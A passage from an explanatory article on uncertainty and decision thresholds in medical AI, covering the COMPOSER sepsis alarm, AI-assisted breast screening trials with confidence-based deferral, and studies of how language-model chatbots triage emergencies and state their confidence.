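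COMPOSER does not have that guarantee, because its designers did not choose the stored cases at random. They chose them by setting limits on missing data and on the network's errors, and picked the limits that gave the best predictions. A patient can therefore be marked indeterminate because of gaps in the record, or because the network did badly on similar patients. This helps explain why the check withheld far more than 5% of results. In intensive care, it marked as indeterminate 25% to 28% of hours for patients without sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours that counted as septic.

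### Fewer false alarms, and silence about some patients

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by a simpler neural network using the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of about one every 10 minutes. In Emory's emergency departments, the reduction was 78%.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label for these reductions, but it may not explain all of them. The label removed only about a quarter of the hours without sepsis in intensive care. To explain an 85% reduction in false alarms, those hours would have had to contain 85% of the false alarms. COMPOSER also differed from the simpler network in other ways, including its treatment of old measurements. Comparing COMPOSER with and without the label would separate the label's effect from the effects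 of these other differences.

The paper's other figures also raise doubts about the size of the reduction. COMPOSER's alarms were correct 24% of the time, and the simpler network's 23%. If these percentages are based on the same alarms as the hourly rates, correct alarms must also have fallen by about 84%, which does not fit with COMPOSER's sensitivity of nearly 80%. The percentages and the hourly rates are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

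At San Diego, COMPOSER was compared with Epic's original alert, a product already in use. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department the false alarm rates were almost the same, 0.047 and 0.05 per patient per hour, but COMPOSER's alarms typically came 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's. Some of COMPOSER's false alarms were still useful, since about half were for patients who had another serious problem, such as needing a ventilator, or who developed sepsis later.

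The indeterminate label can also leave patients who have sepsis without a score. Across the groups tested, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours marked indeterminate. If 4% of all hours in intensive care count as septic, a rough calculation from the percentages above implies that about 2% of indeterminate hours do. A hospital that thinks a check is worthwhile at a 1% chance of sepsis would check all patients with this label, while one that sets the threshold at 4% would check none of them on this evidence alone.

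Withholding a score without telling anyone therefore amounts to deciding not to act. When San Diego started using COMPOSER, nurses got an alert only for a score above the threshold, so an indeterminate patient presumably looked the same to them as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should handle indeterminate cases. They suggest sorting them by cause, so that a patient with many missing measurements might prompt staff to order lab tests.

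*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, COMPOSER-LLM, which passes some difficult cases to a language model. When a patient's risk score falls in a range where few alarms are correct, the language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure and alcohol withdrawal, which can look like sepsis. This gives the software new information for its decision, but the extra step is triggered by uncertain scores, not by unfamiliar patients.

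### Did patients do better?

Two emergency departments in San Diego switched on COMPOSER's alerts in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the two years before with 1,152 in the five months after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and the severity of patients' illness predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths among the 1,152 patients.

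More than half of that difference comes from the model's prediction that mortality would rise. Actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed drop was only 0.8 points. The predicted rise is plausible because the later period covered a winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But an error in the prediction would change the result directly, and no other emergency department served as a comparison over the same months.

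The drop was statistically significant at one of the two hospitals but not at the other. Staff had also spent six months preparing for the launch, and the extra attention to sepsis may have helped by itself. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses told a doctor about the alert, but nurses were probably quicker to do so for patients who looked ill. The study did not cover patients without sepsis, who might have received antibiotics they didn't need.

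The largest randomised trial tested a much simpler alarm. SCREEN, published in 2025, covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alarm triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. All wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at randomly assigned times.

According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The adjustment matters because visible alerts came later, during more of the pandemic, when twice as many patients arrived with COVID-19. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing, and a physician writing in Sensible Medicine criticised the published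 paper for not discussing the difference between the raw and adjusted results.

There were also signs of harm. More patients began dialysis on the wards with visible alerts (4.5% against 3.6%), and the adjusted odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher there. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% received new antibiotics when it was visible and 72% when it was silent.

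Trials of machine-learning alarms have been smaller, with mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 trial with 142 intensive care patients in which mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the alarm. It also includes *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), a trial in four children's emergency departments that found no material effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that an alarm in a Thai hospital raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

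That review also covers a trial of 598 patients in which an early warning flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The flag was Epic's sepsis score, so even a score that had performed poorly in Michigan could help when someone was ready to act on it. None of these trials compared a model that withholds uncertain scores with one that always gives a score, so the case for withholding them is still based on counts of false alarms.

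### When staff stop responding

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them slowly, after too many false ones. It can lead nurses to respond to fewer sepsis cases with a more sensitive alarm than with a less sensitive one. Suppose a low threshold catches 80% of cases but sets off so many alarms that nurses act on only half of them. They would then respond to 40% of cases. If a higher threshold caught only 60% of cases but nurses acted on 80% of its alarms, they would respond to 48%.

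San Diego's emergency departments had few alerts, about 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 6% of them without giving a response, and that share did not rise over the five months. In SCREEN, patients who set off a visible alert had a median of three, and nurses acknowledged an alert for 73% of these patients. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required nurses to acknowledge alerts. These figures fit with alarm fatigue but don't prove it, because the hospitals differed in many other ways. A click on an alert is also weak evidence that a nurse examined the patient.

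Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the alarm for several hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce alerts from Epic's new version, but each remaining alert would be just as likely to be wrong. Alerts could also include the odds of sepsis. Including odds improved compliance in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, and nurses might likewise respond better to "a one in five chance of sepsis" than to a warning without odds. That would work only if the stated chances were calibrated for their own hospital.

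### An interval around one patient's risk

Some statisticians want medical software to show how uncertain each patient's risk estimate is. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that most models give only one figure for each patient, though a different sample of patients might have produced a very different model. Researchers can measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the original patients, allowing repeats, and refitting the model to each sample. The range of risks that these models give the same patient shows how much the figure depends on who happened to be in the data.

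Riley and colleagues calculated the uncertainty around individual patients' risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. A model built from 40,830 patients gave fairly narrow ranges. A model built from 500 estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%. They argue that a doctor who sees only the 24% could trust it too much, and that wide intervals can also reveal groups of patients whom the data represent poorly.

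Under decision theory, however, doctors should act on the average risk, as in the earlier example of a risk that might be 2% or 18%. If the heart patient's average risk is 24% and treatment is worthwhile above 20%, the patient should be treated, even though the interval reaches down to 8%.

Riley and colleagues accept this framework but show that working out the uncertainty can change the average. In their example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, so he should decline. This correction reverses decisions only when the risk is close to the threshold, where the patient loses little on average by choosing the wrong option.

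The stronger argument for intervals is that they show when more evidence would be useful. Riley and colleagues quote Andrew Vickers and others, who wrote that "decision analysis tells us which decision to make for now" and that low confidence in it calls for more research. An interval that crosses the treatment threshold suggests that a better model could change the decision, but it is a poor guide to whether a doctor should order a test. In the example of Pauker and Kassirer's rule, a patient with a risk of exactly 10% should have the test even if nobody doubts that figure, because the test can show whether this patient is one of the ten in a hundred.

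Patients may want the interval for other reasons. A relative of someone with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told the researchers that knowing the uncertainty around a "70% chance of survival" might have changed the choice of treatment. Other people may find the interval confusing or frightening. Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing it to every patient, but they want it available to doctors and to those who decide whether a hospital should use the model.

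A bootstrapped interval can also be narrow and wrong. It measures how much the model would vary with a different sample from the same population, so it may miss a change in the population itself. When researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence on new patients, those with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. COMPOSER's check looks for patients with unusual measurements, so it can detect some changes of this kind, but not one that alters what normal-looking measurements imply, as a new treatment might. Such a change shows up only in outcomes, so the San Diego team also regularly checked how many cases COMPOSER caught and how many of its alarms were correct, and planned to retrain it if either figure fell too far.

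## Breast screening: sorting scans by risk score or by the model's confidence

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, usually of a woman with no symptoms, used to decide whether to recall her for more tests. In most European programmes two radiologists read every scan, and a consensus meeting or a further reader settles difficult cases. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

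AI can share this work by giving each scan a risk score that determines how many radiologists read it, an approach tested in MASAI, a large Swedish trial. Alternatively, the AI can decide alone when it is confident and defer to radiologists when it is not, an approach a Dutch team simulated.

### One reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. The scores are ranks, not probabilities, because the program was set up to give each score to about a tenth of scans. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans scoring 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. When the program produced no score, two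 radiologists read the scan as usual, which is safer than sending no alert by default.

Lång and colleagues reported how many cancers radiologists found at each level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Score | What it triggered | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One reader | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | One reader, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
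| 10, not flagged as extra high | Two readers, with marks | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged as extra high | Two readers, with marks; recall unless clearly a false positive | 490 | 136 | 278 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the group without AI (109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with almost the same number of needless recalls (772 and 765).

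The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and tend to be more dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

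Despite the higher sensitivity, interval cancers fell by much less than detection rose. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Unless chance explains much of the gap, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could mean treating women for cancers that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive growths most likely to be harmless. Results from later screening rounds should make this clearer.

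MASAI also tested several changes at once. In the AI group, fewer scans had a second reading, and radiologists could see the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show the effect of the sorting by itself. The marks probably account for much of the gain in detection, since removing a second reader cannot increase the number of cancers found.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

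In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a scheme in which the AI decides some cases alone. Their study appeared in *Radiology*, and RSNA, its publisher, summarised it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They used 41,469 scans of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. They chose the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

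For each scan, the AI produced a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the scan. Otherwise, the malignancy score alone determined whether the woman was recalled.

The team tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, the technique that Almeida and colleagues used for weather. In an earlier paper, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, had compared the variance of such outputs with the entropy of their average. In the *Radiology* study, the best measure was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

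H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 100%.

| | Double reading | AI alone | AI when confident, otherwise double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans read by radiologists | 100% | 0% | 61.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | Set to be similar | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 52.8 | 23.7 |

The AI separated cancers from normal scans much better when it was confident (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87). In the confident group, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but that group contained only about 77 cancers, too few to rule out a much larger gap.

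Entropy depends only on the average probability, not on how much the repeated runs disagreed, so the AI's "confident" scans are roughly those with very low or very high scores. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* also reports on a scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent only the higher-scoring scans to radiologists. To keep detection and recall rates similar, it had to send them 91.1% of all scans, compared with 61.9% under the confidence scheme. Measuring uncertainty may not explain the whole difference. In the confidence scheme the AI could also recall women itself, and cancers it found that way could make up for any it dismissed. The test half also contained fewer than 200 cancers, so one low-scoring cancer could shift the threshold a long way.

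The study by Verboom's team was a retrospective simulation, whereas MASAI was a randomised trial. The team reused decisions radiologists had made years earlier under normal conditions, so the results cannot show how the same radiologists would read if the AI had already removed 38% of the scans.

### When to ask a person

The classical rule for deferral, which C. K. Chow set out in 1970, is to defer when the expected cost of the model's best decision exceeds the cost of asking a person. Let p be the probability of cancer, M the cost of a missed cancer, R the cost of a needless recall and D the cost of having radiologists read the scan. Dismissing the scan costs pM on average and recalling the woman costs (1 − p)R. The AI should defer when the smaller of these is greater than D, that is, when

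D/M < p < 1 − D/R.

Suppose we assign a penalty of 1 to each reading by a radiologist, 20 to a needless recall and 2,000 to a missed cancer. The AI should then dismiss scans with a probability of cancer below 0.05%, recall women whose probability is above 95%, and leave the rest to radiologists. The table applies these invented penalties to the cancer rates in MASAI and assumes for now that radiologists make no mistakes.

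| Score | Chance of cancer | Cost of dismissing | Cost of recalling | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.02% | 0.4 | 20 | 1 | Dismiss |
| 8 or 9 | 0.47% | 9.4 | 19.9 | 1 | Ask |
| 10 | 3.0% | 60 | 19.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 10, extra high | 28% | 555 | 14.4 | 1 | Ask |

Radiologists read about 5,000 of the scans in the first row for each cancer they found, so a programme that considers a missed cancer worse than 5,000 readings should keep having radiologists read them.

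The result in the last row depends on how many cancers the radiologists miss. If they miss more than about 2.4% of those in the extra-high group, recalling every woman in it becomes better than asking them, because this example treats a needless recall as much less serious than a missed cancer. The MASAI researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet the radiologists recalled only 39% of them. A programme that weighs the two errors this way would need to find out how many cancers were among the other 61%.

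The most doubtful scans also change when one error is more harmful than the other. Here, dismissing and recalling have the same expected harm when p is about 1%, so automatic decisions do the most expected harm there. But the entropy at 1% is only 0.08, which suggests a very confident prediction. A calibrated model that deferred only when its entropy was high would therefore decide these scans itself. Entropy suits a user for whom both errors are equally harmful, which is far from true in cancer screening.

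In another approach, learned deferral, the model can answer "ask an expert" instead of giving a diagnosis, and it learns when to do so as it learns to diagnose. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared this approach with simple uncertainty thresholds, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and found the thresholds a promising alternative.

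### Confident scores that are wrong

A score near 0 or 1 indicates confidence, but it is reliable only if it is calibrated. Verboom told RSNA that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose a model gives each scan in a group a 0.01% chance of cancer, but 0.1% of the women have it. With the costs above, the expected cost of dismissing each scan appears to be 0.2 but is actually 2, so radiologists should have read them all.

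The Dutch results include one cancer found at screening that the AI would have confidently dismissed. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Her scan had a malignancy score of 30 and an entropy of 0.57, which corresponds to a stated probability of about 13%. The AI would have treated the scan as a certain negative because the team had chosen the threshold based on results from past scans, not because the score was close to zero. The first radiologist also judged the scan normal, but the second disagreed, and the woman was recalled after arbitration.

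Establishing reliability at such low cancer rates takes a lot of data. Even if 6,000 dismissed scans include no cancers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.05%, the limit in the worked example. In the Dutch test half, the AI would have dismissed about 7,800 scans, including that one cancer. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.07%, even before counting interval cancers.

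Deferral based on confidence cannot catch errors like this, because the model does not flag them. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 cancers and found that 26 had received the lowest of ten AI scores. Of these, 23 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had also missed and which may not have been visible on the scan. Only three of the 949 cancers found at screening had the lowest score. This is reassuring if AI is to replace radiologists for the lowest-scoring scans, but neither would catch most of the 26 cancers at screening.

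### Leaving scans unread

AITIC, a Spanish trial published in 2026, tested whether AI can dismiss low-risk scans without a human reading them. It included 31,301 women in Córdoba. Every scan went through two strategies in parallel, according to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer. One was standard double reading, and in the other, the AI classified low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every scan also had a standard reading, the researchers could check the AI's dismissals without women having to depend on them.

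The AI strategy left about two-thirds of the scans unread. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Leaving scans unread cannot find cancers, so the gain in detection must have come from how the radiologists and the AI handled the remaining third. A programme could read every scan and still have that gain, but it would save much less work.

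In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal scans by itself. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main evidence, the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI reporting scans alone. AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary reading, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. AITIC is closer to what the certificate permits, but it took place in one Spanish screening unit and is not evidence of how well Vara's software would perform.

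### New scanners and new software

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the scans of 115,973 British women. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. The scans in Verboom's study all came from the older type, so her team's thresholds might also need changing for newer machines.

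Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with thresholds based on scans from 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI ranked scans as well as it had before the move to London (the AUC was 0.98 in both cases), but the old thresholds no longer selected the same share of women. A system that acts alone on its stated confidence is vulnerable to this kind of distribution shift. Entropy offers little protection, because an unfamiliar scanner can push scores towards 0 or 1, where entropy is low. The conformal check in COMPOSER does at least test for unfamiliar inputs, by comparing each patient with stored cases.

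The London shift was easy to notice because recalls were so high. If a new scanner lowered the scores instead, staff might welcome the fall in recalls, and the missed cancers would emerge only over the following years. Kelly and colleagues found that, even with 9,266 scans, large weekly variation made changes in performance hard to detect.

Software updates can have similar effects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that installs an update therefore needs to recheck its thresholds, even if the new version is better.

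Vara says its software monitors each site's scanners, recall rates and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This is a sensible safeguard against gradual drift, but changes in the detection rate take a long time to show because screening finds cancer in only about six women in 1,000.

### The scans that radiologists still read

Sorting by risk gives radiologists a set of scans in which cancer is much more common. In AITIC, they read about a third of the scans, with roughly one detected cancer in every 50 instead of one in 160. In the Dutch study, sorting by confidence gave radiologists images that were harder to read, but cancer was no more common among them. The cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among the scans left to radiologists and 9.8 per 1,000 among those left to the AI.

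A change in how often cancer appears can affect radiologists' judgment. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to recall fewer women when they knew a group was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. They showed radiologists the scores partly to encourage this. Needless recalls did not increase overall in MASAI, but the researchers warned that radiologists might rely too heavily on the AI as they grew used to it.

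Radiologists are also a weaker safeguard on harder images than their usual accuracy suggests. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists had made more mistakes on scans with uncertain AI results. They still caught more cancers than the AI on those scans at the same rate of false alarms, so deferring to them was worthwhile. But a hospital would overestimate the benefit if it used radiologists' average performance. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results, so they would make up a larger share of the scans sent to radiologists.

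The share of reading time saved may also be smaller than the share of scans removed. If the scans that reach radiologists take twice as long to read as the ones the AI handles, removing 38% of scans saves only about 24% of reading time. Verboom's team did not measure reading times.

Some of the work may also move to more senior staff. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI, ordinary human readings fell by 46% and total reading time fell by 32%, but readings at arbitration rose by 60%. Some British services use radiographers for ordinary readings but not for arbitration, so the extra work would go to the people in shortest supply. In MASAI, the rate of consensus meetings was almost the same in both groups, at 3.8% of women in the AI group and 3.7% in the other. Another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast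 cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, added to senior readers' work by design. If the human readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her scan, two or three experienced readers looked at it again.

Verboom reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would raise the share of scans read by radiologists only from 61.9% to about 62.4%, because the AI alone accounted for 19% of recalls in the simulation, or about 4.5 women per 1,000. It would not help women with cancer whose scans the AI had cleared.

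If a programme leaves two-thirds of its scans unread and then has to return a site to full human reading because monitoring detects a fault, that site's radiologists will suddenly have about three times as many scans to read. The safeguard works only if the programme has kept enough trained readers to handle them.

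## Chatbots that give medical advice, and how language models state their confidence

Clinicians wrote a case to test ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who is wheezing and has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. Three physicians judged that the patient should go to an emergency department, but in 15 of the 16 versions of the case, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tight chest may act on the answer without consulting anyone else, whereas a doubtful scan in breast screening can go to a radiologist.

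### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

The asthma case comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, and whether the scenario included a misleading remark from a friend or relative or an obstacle to getting care, which produced 960 replies. In each reply, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

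Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. ChatGPT Health did this in 33 of 64 replies (52%) about clear emergencies. The 64 replies covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

| Emergency | Replies that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
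| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

In another test on stroke, meningitis, a torn aorta and severe allergic reactions, none of the chatbot's 128 replies under-triaged the patient. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. The chatbot also recommended a doctor's appointment in most of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

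A separate trigger in the service is meant to display a banner with a crisis line when someone may be suicidal. It fired for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the description gave only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal blood results. Normal blood results do not make suicide less likely, so the trigger was responding to something other than the risk of suicide.

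OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually go the way they did in the test and called the result "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

### The likely course or the dangerous one

Suppose a needless trip to the emergency department does one-fiftieth as much harm as arriving too late with respiratory failure. Under the cost-loss rule, the asthma patient should go if the chance of respiratory failure is above 2%. Being able to speak in full sentences might cut that chance from 20% to 5%, but the advice should stay the same because 5% is still above 2%.

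Some of the chatbot's explanations suggest that it based its advice on the most likely course of the illness instead. It noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". For ketoacidosis, it often named the condition correctly but called it mild and recommended waiting, so misdiagnosis does not explain those errors.

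We cannot tell from the study whether the model's estimate of the risk or its threshold for recommending urgent care was wrong. A language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with each reply, but their article gives no results for it, and they did not ask how likely the patient was to get dangerously worse. If the model put that chance at 10% and still recommended waiting, its threshold was wrong, whereas if it put the chance at 0.1%, its estimate was wrong. The researchers suspect a bias towards the middle of the four-level scale, which would explain the error without either fault.

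### Other models and other ways of asking

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used one version of each case and changed how they asked the question. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

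| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. This kind of advice works in two stages, like the trigger for flood aid in Bangladesh. The researchers had two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reduce such answers to one of the four levels, and told them to ignore the conditions attached. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers, one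 for each medical condition, considered them appropriate and safe.

These results partly support OpenAI's objection. About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient, which the original test did not allow. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health, and their tests also stopped after one reply, so they cannot show whether patients would have checked their glucose or what advice the model would have given next. Because each format produced new answers, the tests also cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

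*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a broader test using 112 invented psychiatric cases, found fewer missed emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 replies to emergency cases, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. Of all their errors, 97% were overly cautious.

Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, but the chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore worked out a correction for each chatbot, which might convert its "within 24 to 48 hours" to "within a week". Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68% in the 13 chatbots still available, and none of them caught fewer emergencies. As with Epic's sepsis score, the same ranking needed a different threshold for each system. The researchers tested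 the corrections on reworded descriptions of the same cases, so it is not yet known whether they would work for new patients.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also found differences between models, using questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk replies per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Fifty replies per model are too few to rank models with similar results, and all of these tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

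### Getting a confidence figure out of a language model

A trigger based on probability needs a number, which a chatbot's reply does not usually include. One source is the language model itself, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the reply has to be a single letter, the probability of "D" can serve as the model's confidence in answer D. This is harder with free text, because the probability is split between replies such as "go to the emergency department" and "call an ambulance", which both treat the case as an emergency.

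A model trained only to predict text can have well-calibrated token probabilities, because that training penalises misplaced probability. Developers then train chatbots further, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, and this can make the calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the change on multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before the further training to 0.074 after it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the 2026 triage tests do not show how much the same training affects current models, because they used only chatbots that had already had it.

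The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities on several sets of questions. They asked four general models to give probabilities for four actions: asking for more information, or recommending self-care, non-urgent care, or urgent care. They also tested Jev, a model built to return probabilities for a fixed list of actions. Asking for more information was the right action at 37 of the test's 135 decision points.

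| Model | Calibration error | Times it correctly asked for more information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.13 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT Luna | 0.20 | 4 of 37 |
| Jev | 0.23 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT Sol | 0.24 | 10 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.32 | 0 of 37 |

A model that claimed to be 85% sure but was right 61% of the time would have an error of 0.24. In tests by You and colleagues, the models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with more. A forecast that gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each action was in other cases, had an error of only 0.009, but it could not distinguish between patients.

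The models' failure to ask for more information depended heavily on the question they were given. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it recognised 36 of the 37 cases that needed more, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 that did not. With a threshold chosen on other cases to limit false alarms, it caught 26 of the 37 and wrongly flagged 15 of the 98. Rewording a question of this kind changed 15 of its 135 decisions, so a designer who sets a threshold also has to keep the wording constant.

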